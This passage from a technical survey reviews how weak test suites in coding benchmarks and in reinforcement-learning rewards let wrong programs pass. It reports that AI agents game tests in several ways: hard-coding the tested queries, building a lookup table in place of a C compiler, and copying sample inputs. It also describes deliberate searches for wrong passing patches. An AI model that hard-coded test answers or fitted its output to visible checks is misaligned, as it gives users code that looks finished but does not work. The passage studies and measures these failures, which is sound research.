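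These checks also forced Rajan to correct the paper's first version, from June 2026. That version counted 14 of the same 49 tasks (28.6%) as hackable, but on three of those 14, the only patches that passed were the reference solution itself. It also relied on the judge to claim that nine of 11 tasks had been repaired. Rajan's code had contained two silent errors. One made the repair step use the wrong set of patches, and the other caused tests to run on patches that had been only partly applied.

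The November version runs each repair test and requires it to pass on the reference solution and fail on the wrong patch. With these requirements, the method produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data. Model-written tests can repair a weak suite, but only if they are run against both programs.

### 43.5% or 0.9% of the same benchmark

TestJack, the method of Yao and colleagues, examines each accepted patch separately:

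1. A model splits the task description into requirements and notes which of them the benchmark's tests cover.
2. It searches the patch for code that the tests never run, stored answers and other possible faults.
3. For each suspected fault, it writes a test of the required behavior. The test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the patch.
4. A reviewing model compares the test with the task description and rejects it if it demands anything that the description doesn't ask for.

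TestJack counts a patch as refuted if at least one test survives. Requirements only implied by the description count if at most half of the models skip them.

The method refuted 1,545 of 4,487 accepted patches, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Accepted patches | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
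| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The overall rate depends heavily on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks with handwritten tests that are meant to accept any correct solution. Without it, the rate falls to 18.6%. DeepSWE also contributes about 25 accepted patches per task, so one weak test can add many faulty patches to the count.

One refuted patch was for a SWE-bench Pro task to make Navidrome, a music server, store the image files for each album. The first requirement was a new database column. The patch collected the file names but never created the column. The benchmark's only graded test checked that the server had collected the name `cover.jpg`. The project's own storage tests failed on the patch with an error about the missing column, but the benchmark did not run them.

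A second case is less clear. Open Library, a book catalogue, needed to move readers' notes between records without overwriting existing notes, and to report how many moves failed. The test contained one conflict, and the patch always reported one failure and abandoned the whole update. It failed new tests with several conflicts, or with one conflict and one note that could move. Yao and colleagues note that the description includes the phrase "one failure", which could have misled the agent, and they make no claim about its intent.

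Rajan also checked accepted patches on DeepSWE and judged only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) to be wrong. The two audits used different versions of the benchmark, and Rajan looked only at the five highest-scoring models whose patches were available. The larger difference lies in the rule for calling a patch wrong, as Rajan's successive filters show:

| Stage of Rajan's audit | Patches left |
|---|---|
| Accepted patches checked | 1,344 |
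| Answer differently from the reference solution on a stated requirement | 542 (40.3%) |
| Two models, working separately, both call the patch wrong | 47 (3.5%) |
| A stricter model review confirms it | 12 (0.9%) |

At the second stage, Rajan's figure is close to TestJack's 43.5%. The match is partly luck because the patches were different, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from how each audit judges the differences it finds. TestJack refutes a patch if the failed test checks something the description requires, so a single missed detail is enough. Rajan requires several models to agree that the patch is a wrong fix. In the last stage, the review classified 20 of the 47 as harmless and left 15 undecided.

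TestJack's rate also depends on its procedure. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper version that takes the tests written for a few patches and runs them on every other patch for the same task. It refuted 64.0% of the same DeepSWE patches, but the full method agreed with only half of those refutations. The researchers attributed the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions, which they found in 29 of the 113 tasks.

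The 43.5% figure supports the claim that many accepted patches miss some requirement, as a model reads the description, but it doesn't show that 43.5% of them would be useless to whoever asked for the change. The 0.9% figure is a lower bound on clear errors. When Rajan ran the new tests for those 12 patches on all the accepted patches for the same eight tasks, the tests rejected another 19 that nobody had reviewed. Models made the judgements in both audits. To narrow the range, people who know the projects would need to read a random sample of the disputed patches.

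### Right patches that the tests reject

The audits so far looked for incorrect patches that pass the tests, but tests can also reject correct patches. In 2026, OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently. Aggarwal and Hu report that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The 59.4% applies only to tasks where agents struggle, which are the most likely to have unfair tests.

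A later OpenAI audit covered all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An automated method classified 27.4% of them as broken, and human annotators classified 34.1% as broken. OpenAI summarised this as about 30%. Overly strict tests were among the main causes, but the figure also includes tasks with other defects.

Aggarwal and Hu used two model judges to look for strict tests directly. One Django task the judges flagged involves a template filter that should join a string to a "lazy" string, whose value Django computes only when needed. The developers fixed the problem by changing lazy objects in general, and their tests also require that two lazy whole numbers can be added. An agent that repairs only the filter does what the issue asks but fails the tests.

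The 30 leading agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might just be harder, so the researchers had a model loosen the strict requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. For comparison, they had the model loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed patches passed.

Some of the 61% must be wrong patches that passed because the tests were weaker. Counting all of the 61% as correct would raise the agents' scores by up to 12 points, about as much as they fell on average under SWE-ABS's stricter tests. The two corrections can't simply cancel, because they apply to different patches and each relies on tests that a model wrote or changed. A score on SWE-bench Verified could be several points too high or too low.

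Using the reference solution as the oracle in an audit can lead to patches being wrongly rejected over behavior the task description doesn't define. Yao and colleagues describe a DeepSWE task about a log window that should follow new entries only while the user is at the bottom. The description asks for an `is_following_end` flag but doesn't define it for windows with automatic scrolling switched off. The reference solution sets the flag to false in that case. All 30 accepted patches set it to true because the window is at the end, and all 30 failed the new test. TestJack classed this as a fault in the description and did not refute the patches.

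Similar disagreements came up in older work on automatic repair. Among the Java patches that Ye and colleagues collected, generated tests flagged 16 that people had labelled correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that ten of these were the mislabelled patches mentioned earlier and the other six were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from inputs the program was never meant to accept, and others from quirks of the reference solution. In the SWE-smith data, Rajan's reviewers found 15 patches that followed the issue more closely than the reference solution did.

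### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) tried to correct both kinds of error in SWE-bench Pro. One model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. Another examined failed runs from four agent set-ups to determine whether the agent or the task was at fault. Together they flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. A final review then covered the whole set. In all, the team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

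| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading set-up or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

More than half of the repairs changed only how the benchmark runs the tests or reads their results, for instance by limiting a run to the relevant part of the project, so the 480 is not a count of tasks with wrong tests.

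The team dealt with unfair tests by changing the instructions. In one task, a program had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The test expected the name "Sample", but agents that followed the instructions returned "Sample.app". Once the instructions said to remove ".app", all five systems solved the task, which none had solved before. To check each correction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new instructions. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

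It treated weak tests differently. One task asked for a cache, a store of recent results, but its tests covered only the error cases, so a cache that stored nothing would pass. The engineers discarded 33 tasks like this and repaired one by adding a single check, rather than writing new tests. This was quick and avoided the mistakes that Rajan found in model-written tests, but any weak test that nobody flagged stayed in the benchmark.

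The team ran 11 systems on the new version. The best solved 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest solved 87.2%. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks, spread across the projects, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to pass each one with a wrong patch, once with only what an agent would see and once with the tests visible. A patch counted as wrong only if it failed an extra test that the reference solution passed.

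The model succeeded on 23 of the 100 tasks, which is consistent with a rate of 16% to 32% across the benchmark. One wrong patch, meant to rewrite search queries, contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another, meant to block unsafe arguments to a program, blocked only the two used in the tests. On 35 more tasks, a patch passed, but Rajan could not determine whether it was correct. The count excludes these tasks.

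These patches came from a model that was trying to find gaps, so it doesn't follow that 23% of the agents' accepted solutions are wrong. Nobody has published the actual rate for the new version. It could matter a good deal at the top of the ranking, because the best system failed only four tasks. If even 1% of its 638 accepted patches were wrong, the wrong patches would outnumber its recorded failures.

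## Large programs written by agents against a visible test suite

A SWE-bench patch changes a small part of a program that already works, but agents also write whole programs from a specification, running a visible test suite as they go. The larger the program, the more faults the tests can miss, partly because features can fail in combination as well as individually. The number of tests needed to check each feature once grows in proportion to the number of features, but the number of combinations grows much faster.

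| Features | Pairs of features | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |

Most combinations of features work without special attention if the features share well-designed code. Failures arise when a programmer writes each feature separately, as in the SQL database described earlier, whose grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

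### Thirty programs with two test suites each

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues released SpecBench to measure this problem. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task the agent gets a specification, a skeleton of the code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks a single feature. An average of 93 held-out tests then check combinations of those features. The measure is a simple subtraction:

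gap = visible pass rate - held-out pass rate

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. They argue that an honest program would pass both suites, because the specification requires every combination that the held-out tests use and the reference program passes all of those tests.

They made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode running several other models. A separate search program prompted the agent again and again and chose which version of the code to continue from. They compared three such strategies:

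- **Linear** always continues from the latest version.
- **Autoresearch** also refines one version at a time, but keeps the one with the best visible score so far.
- **AIDE** grows a tree of versions. It picks a promising one and has the agent debug or improve it, or it starts a new draft.

Three of the four researchers, who all work at Weco AI, also wrote the paper that introduced AIDE, so they were partly testing their own method.

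Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% under almost every combination of agent and strategy, while scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies. Zhao and colleagues report that the gap grows with the size of the reference program. They put the growth at 28 points per tenfold increase in size in the abstract and 27 in the body, where they specify that it applies to the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds. On that trend, the 90th-percentile gap would be about 50 points larger for the kernel than for the JSON parser. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

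The fit is loose, with an R-squared of 0.21, so code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Larger tasks also have fewer visible tests per line of code. The reference programs average about 5,000 lines for the short tasks and 46,000 for the long ones, but the agent gets about 50 visible tests either way, which is one per 100 lines on the short tasks and one per 800 or more on the long ones. The trend therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of having fewer tests per line.

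Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model's gap was zero. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, which they call a coarse proxy for ability. This difference would not have been apparent from scores on the visible tests, since weak and strong models both passed nearly all of them.

No search strategy was consistently best. With Codex, AIDE produced the highest held-out scores and Autoresearch the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap. Longer searches didn't reliably help. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and the worst gaps often grew.

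The 2,900-line table that stood in for a C compiler came from one of these searches. Earlier in the same run, AIDE had a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The table was useless as a compiler but scored higher on the visible tests, so AIDE kept it, as the earlier formula for selection would predict.

Zhao and colleagues also tried improving the visible tests by adding ones that combine features and, in one version, ones about as hard as the held-out tests. The SQL database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, the C compiler's rose by 25 points, and on several tasks the gap barely changed. The database has only 11 held-out tests, so its improvement amounts to about three tests. Harder visible tests can also shrink a gap without any change to the program, because they lower the visible pass rate.

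### Other explanations for the gap

A program can score lower on held-out tests than on visible ones without having been fitted to the visible ones. If each feature works in 95% of its uses and failures are independent, the pass rate is 95% for tests that need one feature, 86% for tests that need three, and 77% for tests that need five. If the visible tests each need one feature and the held-out tests need three or five, the gap is 9 or 18 points. The reference program passes the held-out tests, which shows that they can be passed but not that they are as easy as the visible ones.

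Time limits may also explain part of the gap. Zhao and colleagues stopped each step after ten minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a search typically ended within two to four hours. An agent that has to build an operating system kernel in that time may finish the parts it can check and leave the rest undone. Some of the gap also reflects ability. Zhao and colleagues suggest that on tasks where extra tests made no difference, the combinations are hard to implement.

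A small gap does not necessarily mean that a program works. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, and some of the C compilers with no gap did not work at all.

An earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, had a similar problem with labels. Agents sped up small programs for graphics processors, and the researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the program ran faster on its own but did not speed up the training of a whole model. By that rule, 73.8% of the results were reward hacking. But if an agent doubles the speed of a program that takes up 2% of training time, training gets only 1% faster, which measurement noise could easily hide. The result could then count as reward hacking even though the agent had done what the visible test required.

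A better test compares the gap between an agent's visible and hidden scores with the same gap for a solution known to be good. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) did this for one of 26 engineering tasks, in which agents write a procedure that designs concrete buildings as cheaply as the building code allows. It scored six models' procedures on the buildings the agents could see and on hidden ones, then did the same for the best-known designs. The agents' gap was larger by 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.187. About half of the excess was associated with building size, which counts for more in the hidden set. The remaining 0.05 or so, itself uncertain, might come from fitting the visible buildings.

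This control would not work on SpecBench, because its reference programs pass every test in both suites, so their gap is zero by construction. Having agents write the same programs from the specification alone would be more informative. If their held-out scores were just as low, the visible tests could not be the cause.

On the 21 OWE-Bench tasks where Cole and colleagues could score both sets, 14 models did 18 points better on the visible cases than on the hidden ones, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution and 100 an estimated ceiling. How the researchers chose the hidden cases made a large difference:

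| Relation between visible and hidden cases | Tasks | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 9 | 10.6 |
| Visible cases come with their answers | 4 | 20.9 |
| Hidden cases differ by design | 8 | 23.8 |

The first row is the best evidence of fitting, because the hidden cases there should be about as hard as the visible ones. Two of its nine tasks account for most of the average gap. The gap was 54 points on a task to shorten a script that replays a series of database changes, and 25 points on a task to speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python. On the MicroPython task, GPT-6.1 Sol built shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs and left the interpreter's core mostly unchanged. Gemini 4 Argon hard-coded fast versions of functions from the practice programs, and these failed the hidden checks. On five of the other seven tasks, the gap was at most 3.1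 points.

Cole and colleagues audited all 2,912 runs for deliberate exploits, including hard-coded answers, and found attempts in only 38 (1.3%), so most of the gap must have another source. Agents often tested too little. On the eight software tasks, 134 of 896 attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

Cole and colleagues also had the same model read the log after each run and predict the hidden score. Its predictions were 21 points too high on average. The researchers gave 192 finished solutions to new runs for another hour, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to compare every change with the existing solution on the visible cases. The second instruction made agents more likely to leave the solution alone but did not raise hidden scores. In 80 of the 92 runs that made a solution worse, the visible score held steady or rose.

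Visible tests were still useful for choosing among solutions. Submitting whichever of eight attempts had the best visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt, about half the gain from choosing by hidden score. On the software tasks, the fraction was only a third.

Hiding every test would avoid the problem, but Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SWE-Marathon* that the instructions would then have to be over-specific, because agents would lack the feedback that engineers normally have. Most of their 20 tasks, which they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours each, therefore provide some visible tests and use stricter hidden ones for the final score. A few have no visible tests because the required output is explicit enough for agents to check against the specification.

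Some gap is normal under this design because the hidden tests are meant to be stricter. None of the 13 combinations of agent and model passed the hidden tests on more than 30% of attempts. Some wrong programs pass even the hidden tests. The TestJack audit described earlier refuted 15 of 28 solutions that had passed them.

### Mistakes that later work builds on

Large programs also grow over many requests, and an agent may build on a fault that its tests missed. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this with 280 chains of 20 requests taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous request, and never learned whether it had passed the hidden tests.

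Ten models completed about 95% of requests when they got each one separately and started from working code. If each of 20 requests had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed 36% of the time. On average, the models got through a whole chain of requests with no failures and no broken tests 39% of the time, or 51% including chains that they had repaired by the end.

Failures also made later failures more likely. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 95.8% of requests when no earlier request in the chain had failed, but on only 61.1% when three or more had. Whether a person or an agent had written the earlier code mattered much less. When the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents did nearly as well on their own code as on the developers', within four percentage points for every model.

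Agents usually submitted work once their own tests passed. When Cuadron and Gupta had models judge whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Telling agents only that verification had failed, and giving them one attempt at repair, raised chain completion from 51% to 59%. Some failures may not be the agents' fault, because a language model wrote the requests from the hidden tests and may have left out something the tests require. Cuadron and Gupta tried to limit this by having three families of models check every request, and they confirmed that the developers' own changes pass all the tests.

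### A C compiler tested against existing suites

Outside benchmarks, agents have built real systems against existing test suites. In early 2026, a researcher at Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler in Rust. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's torture tests, and could build a bootable version of Linux.

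Once the pass rate reached 99%, the agents moved on to compiling real programs, but they all got stuck on the same bug at the same time when compiling the Linux kernel. Carlini then used GCC as an oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in the files compiled with the new compiler, and if it broke, the script could narrow down the search.

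Even after every file worked this way, some pairs of files failed together though each worked separately. Such faults are much harder to find by random selection. If a tenth of the files go to the new compiler, they include a particular faulty file 10% of the time, but both files of a particular pair only about 1% of the time. Carlini had to search for these pairs specifically. New features and repairs also kept breaking things that had worked, so he added automatic checks to prevent this.

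Zhao and colleagues later tested the compiler on SpecBench's C task. It passed 97.8% of the 46 tests that SpecBench normally makes visible and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests, failing 50. Almost all of the difference came from 61 held-out tests that require the compiler to reject an invalid program. For example, it accepted a call that passes three numbers to a function that takes two, a variable declared twice in the same scope, and a `break` statement outside any loop. GCC's torture tests check that valid programs run correctly, so they could not detect this problem.

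The held-out score probably overstates how well the compiler handles new programs. Of the 299 tests, 150 came from the torture suite that Carlini's agents had used during development. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed only 99 of the other 149, or 66%. The 61 tests of invalid programs don't combine features, so on this task the gap measures more than SpecBench's general design suggests.

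Carlini reports that the compiler had 100,000 lines of code and was written without active human intervention, while Zhao and colleagues report 186,000 lines and continuous human supervision. Carlini had planned to let the agents continue after he published his account, which may explain some of the extra code. He did not call the compiler a drop-in replacement for existing ones, and he listed several limits, including the slow code it produced and a part of the Linux build that still needed GCC.

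### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of code written in Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate it into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. He created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is an interested party.

The translation had two advantages that the SpecBench tasks lack. The old program already worked, so agents could follow it file by file. It also came with a test suite of about a million assertions, which the team had written in TypeScript. The tests run Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in.

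Sumner used agent reviewers as well as tests. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

In one fault they caught, the Rust code passed a connection to another program to a library that closes it slightly later, then immediately released the connection's memory. The library would have used the freed memory and then released it again. The code compiled without errors and looked plausible.

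Faults of this kind prompted the translation, and the test suite had often missed them. Bun's developers already ran the suite with AddressSanitizer on every change and fuzzed Bun around the clock, yet version 1.3.14 alone fixed a long list of crashes and memory leaks. Passing the same tests is therefore good evidence that the Rust version behaves like the old one, but weak evidence that such faults are gone.

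The stronger evidence is that Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, except in code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for memory. Sumner kept the translation close to the Zig original and planned to reduce the `unsafe` code after the next release.

Willison (2026) found on 19 July that the new version of Bun was already running inside Claude Code, on what he described as millions of devices, although its developers had not yet put it in a regular release. At that scale, crashes are likely to be noticed quickly, but a wrong result that looks right may go unreported for much longer.

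## Training models with test results as the reward

The agents in the previous section used test results to revise their programs. Developers also use test results to train the model itself, by giving it thousands of programming tasks and rewarding programs that pass. Rewarding a wrong program that passes can make the model more likely to write wrong programs in future, whereas a false pass in a search yields one wrong program.

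### How the reward changes the model

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of programs for one task, often 8 or 16.
2. The training system runs the task's tests on each program.
3. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
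4. The system subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
5. The system adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write programs with a positive advantage and less likely to write programs with a negative one.

Suppose a model writes eight programs for the largest-product task, and the system checks them with the four original tests. Two copies of the correct program `right` and one of the incorrect program `two_largest` pass, and the other five programs fail. The average reward is 3/8, so each passing program gets an advantage of 1.29 and each failing one gets -0.77. Training encourages `two_largest` as much as `right`. If `two_largest` is the only program that passes, its advantage rises to 2.65. If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the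 task has no effect on the model.

The reward applies only to programs the model writes. If a model never writes `table`, training can't reinforce it, even though `table` would pass. The harm from a weak test suite therefore depends on which mistakes the model already tends to make.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Many studies of faulty rewards flip some results at random. If 15% of results flip, a correct program earns 0.85 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.15. A few updates push the model in the wrong direction, but over thousands of updates, training still favors correct programs.

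A fixed test suite makes a different kind of error, because it accepts the same wrong program every time.

| Program | Average reward if 15% of results flip | Reward from the four fixed tests |
|---|---|---|
| `right` | 0.85 | 1 |
| `two_largest` | 0.15 | 1 |
| Adds the two largest numbers | 0.15 | 0 |

More training doesn't help in the last column, because `right` and `two_largest` always earn the same reward. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) uses this difference to question how far the studies of random errors apply to real test suites. Zhang reports that *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner et al., 2026) found little damage with up to 15% random errors, but noted that real checks have persistent biases.

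*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for when a faulty check still works. The condition depends on J, the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass. Errors in the check mainly slow training down if J is above zero, but wrong programs come to dominate the model's output if it is below zero. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the boundary was also at zero.

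J can make a weak test suite look safe because it averages over all wrong programs. A suite that passes every right program and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.8. That average doesn't show that some wrong programs, such as `two_largest`, get the same results as `right` on the four tests.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on simple arithmetic with a checker that repeated systematic errors. Some error patterns only delayed learning, some stopped it at a lower level, and some made performance collapse. Neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicted which would happen. The results show that repeated errors can ruin training, but not how often the errors of a real test suite do, because the researchers designed the patterns by hand and left code to later work.

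*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar objection to earlier claims of robustness. In one study it cites, training still raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems by 67% when up to 40% of rewards were flipped at random. Real checkers usually apply fixed rules, so their errors aren't random.

Corrections for known error rates have the same limitation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts rewards using separate rates for false passes and false rejections. If wrong programs pass 20% of the time and right ones fail 10% of the time, subtracting 0.2 from each reward and dividing by 0.7 makes right programs earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0. The corrections improved training in the paper's experiments, with both artificial and real errors.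 But `right` and `two_largest` both pass the four fixed tests, so both would still earn the same reward, 1.14.

### One model trained on weak and strong tests

Rajan's audit didn't measure how weak tests affect a model trained on them, so Rajan suggested comparing models trained on repaired and unrepaired tasks with the same amount of computing. Zhang ran a preregistered experiment of this kind in July 2026, fixing the design and the main decision rules before seeing the results.

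Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small coding model, on 250 MBPP problems in two ways. Zhang rewarded one version for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing the extra tests that EvalPlus had generated for MBPP+, about 105 per problem. Both versions used groups of eight programs and 400 training steps, and Zhang repeated each with five random seeds. The trained models wrote eight programs for each of 292 problems they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. Zhang scored all of these programs with the extra tests.

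The models trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower than the others, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Zhang had decided beforehand that a gap below 1.5 points would count as harmless.

The models improved only slightly in training, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment rules out a large loss in absolute terms, but the weak tests could still have reduced the gain by a noticeable fraction. Zhang notes that five seeds are too few to reliably detect a true gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

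The training rewards differed much more. Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the extra tests, but did no better on new problems. A developer who judged progress by the training reward would have overestimated these models.

### Where the false passes came from

Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem and ran the original and extra tests on them. A problem's leakiness was the share that failed the extra tests among programs that passed the original ones. This check took little compute and predicted which problems would produce false passes during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the 77 training problems it flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the tests for just 18 problems would remove about half of the false passes.

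Some of these "false passes" may have been correct programs that the extra tests wrongly rejected. Zhang examined all 2,821 of them using written rules, with a person deciding how the rules applied to each problem, and confirmed real bugs in 1,342 (47.57%). Most of the others failed for reasons such as a faulty extra test, an input that the problem didn't allow, a different output convention or a time limit.

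The 47.57% is less certain than the main result. Zhang labels it exploratory, and its interval is wide (36.4% to 60.5%) because false passes cluster in a few problems. It also depends on which reasons the reviewer accepted for not blaming the program, and it fell from 68.84% as the reviewer accepted more of them. Counting every program that failed the extra tests as wrong would have roughly doubled the bug count.

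Zhang's reading is that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ways to pass. Three findings support this:

- **No growth.** False passes made up about 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.
- **The same errors beforehand.** Zhang looked at 11 problems with persistent false passes. On nine of them, the untrained models' false passes gave the typical wrong output at least as often as the trained models' did.
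- **No single trick.** On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another.

The early prediction also fits this interpretation, because a check on the untrained model could work that well only if training left the model's mistakes mostly unchanged.

Selection can still favour wrong code. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false pass, so only wrong programs received a positive advantage. `two_largest` earned 2.65 in this case. This didn't happen often enough, or for long enough, for its effect to show up clearly on new problems.

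Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, after fixing the plan for them in advance.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between leakiness and false passes in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false passes on flagged problems | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False passes confirmed as real bugs | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

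The Llama figure in the last row comes from the least thorough review, so it doesn't show that Llama was affected most. Zhang also doubled the training to 800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models, and the share of false passes still didn't grow. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence, but the Llama test would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time.

One possible sign of harm was that the Qwen model trained on the extra tests did 1.60 points better on new MBPP problems with leaky original tests. But five problems accounted for 60% of that gap, and the DeepSeek model had a 1.39-point gap in the opposite direction, so the result may well be due to chance.

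The study's main limits are that the models were small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters), the training was short, and the problems need only a few lines of code. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training, and cites Zhao and colleagues' finding that the gap between results on visible and held-out tests grows with program size. The extra tests also don't always include the original ones. For 313 of the 378 problems in MBPP+, the two sets have no tests in common, and 1.4% of the programs that the extra tests rewarded failed an original test.

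Zhang, the paper's only author, discloses that language models ran the experiments and drafted the text, and that a person made the final decisions. The code and logs are public, so others can check the numbers.

### When better tests improved the model

Other researchers have found larger benefits from better tests. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write tests for 26,600 contest problems. Compared with earlier tests, theirs raised precision (the share of accepted programs that are right) by 11.23 points and recall (the share of right programs that the tests accept) by 11.03 points. They report that better tests can greatly improve a model's performance after reinforcement learning.

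This doesn't contradict Zhang's result. With the improved tests, a model missed fewer rewards for correct programs and received fewer for wrong ones. Contest problems are also harder than MBPP's, and many need an efficient algorithm, so weak tests may accept slow or partly correct programs that strong tests would reject. A larger model trained for longer also has more to learn, so a difference between test suites is more likely to appear.

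Developers can also improve a training set by removing bad tasks. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that explores each task's code and tests, then judges whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The second judgement was harder. When the best version of the agent judged whether tests matched instructions, 76% of the tasks it passed were good according to human labels, and it passed 87% of the good ones.

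The Qwen Team then trained an internal model with and without this filter. Filtering improved the model's results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. A developer who assumes that such tasks are just hard will spend computing time on tests that no correct program can pass. These are a company's results on its own model. The filter also addresses false rejections at least as much as false passes.

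### Special-casing that earned almost nothing

Training on tests could teach a model to recognise the tested inputs. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, looked for this in a model they had trained on generated contest problems. The model first learned from worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent contest problems, from 59.1% to 63.4%.

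They read 700 programs that the trained model had written for the benchmark's 175 problems. Sixty of them (8.6%) contained special-casing or a guess. Of these, 56 contained sample inputs and outputs copied from the problem description, and four returned a constant or similarly useless answer. Fifty-nine of the 60 failed all the hidden tests. The other passed because it also contained a correct general solution.

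Special-casing therefore had almost no effect on the benchmark score, but it may have earned some reward during training. Wu, Li and colleagues rewarded programs in proportion to the share of tests they passed, so a program that handled only a few inputs could still earn some reward. They noticed that later in training the model sometimes exploited unusual cases for partial rewards.

Their tests contained errors because they had no trusted solutions to supply the expected answers. Instead, they ran several model-written programs on each input and used the most common output. With eight programs from one model, this gave the right answer for 94.7% of test inputs on a set of problems with known answers. In a separate comparison with four programs, taking two from each of two models instead of all four from one raised accuracy from 89.9% to 92.6%, probably because programs from one model tend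 to share mistakes.

Wu, Li and colleagues argue that some of these errors cancel out, because all the programs in a group face the same tests. If a test has the wrong expected answer and every program fails it, every reward falls by the same amount and the advantages don't change. Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove errors that affect some programs differently from others. For example, if the expected answer contains a common mistake, programs that make the mistake pass and correct programs fail.

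### Rewarding partial success

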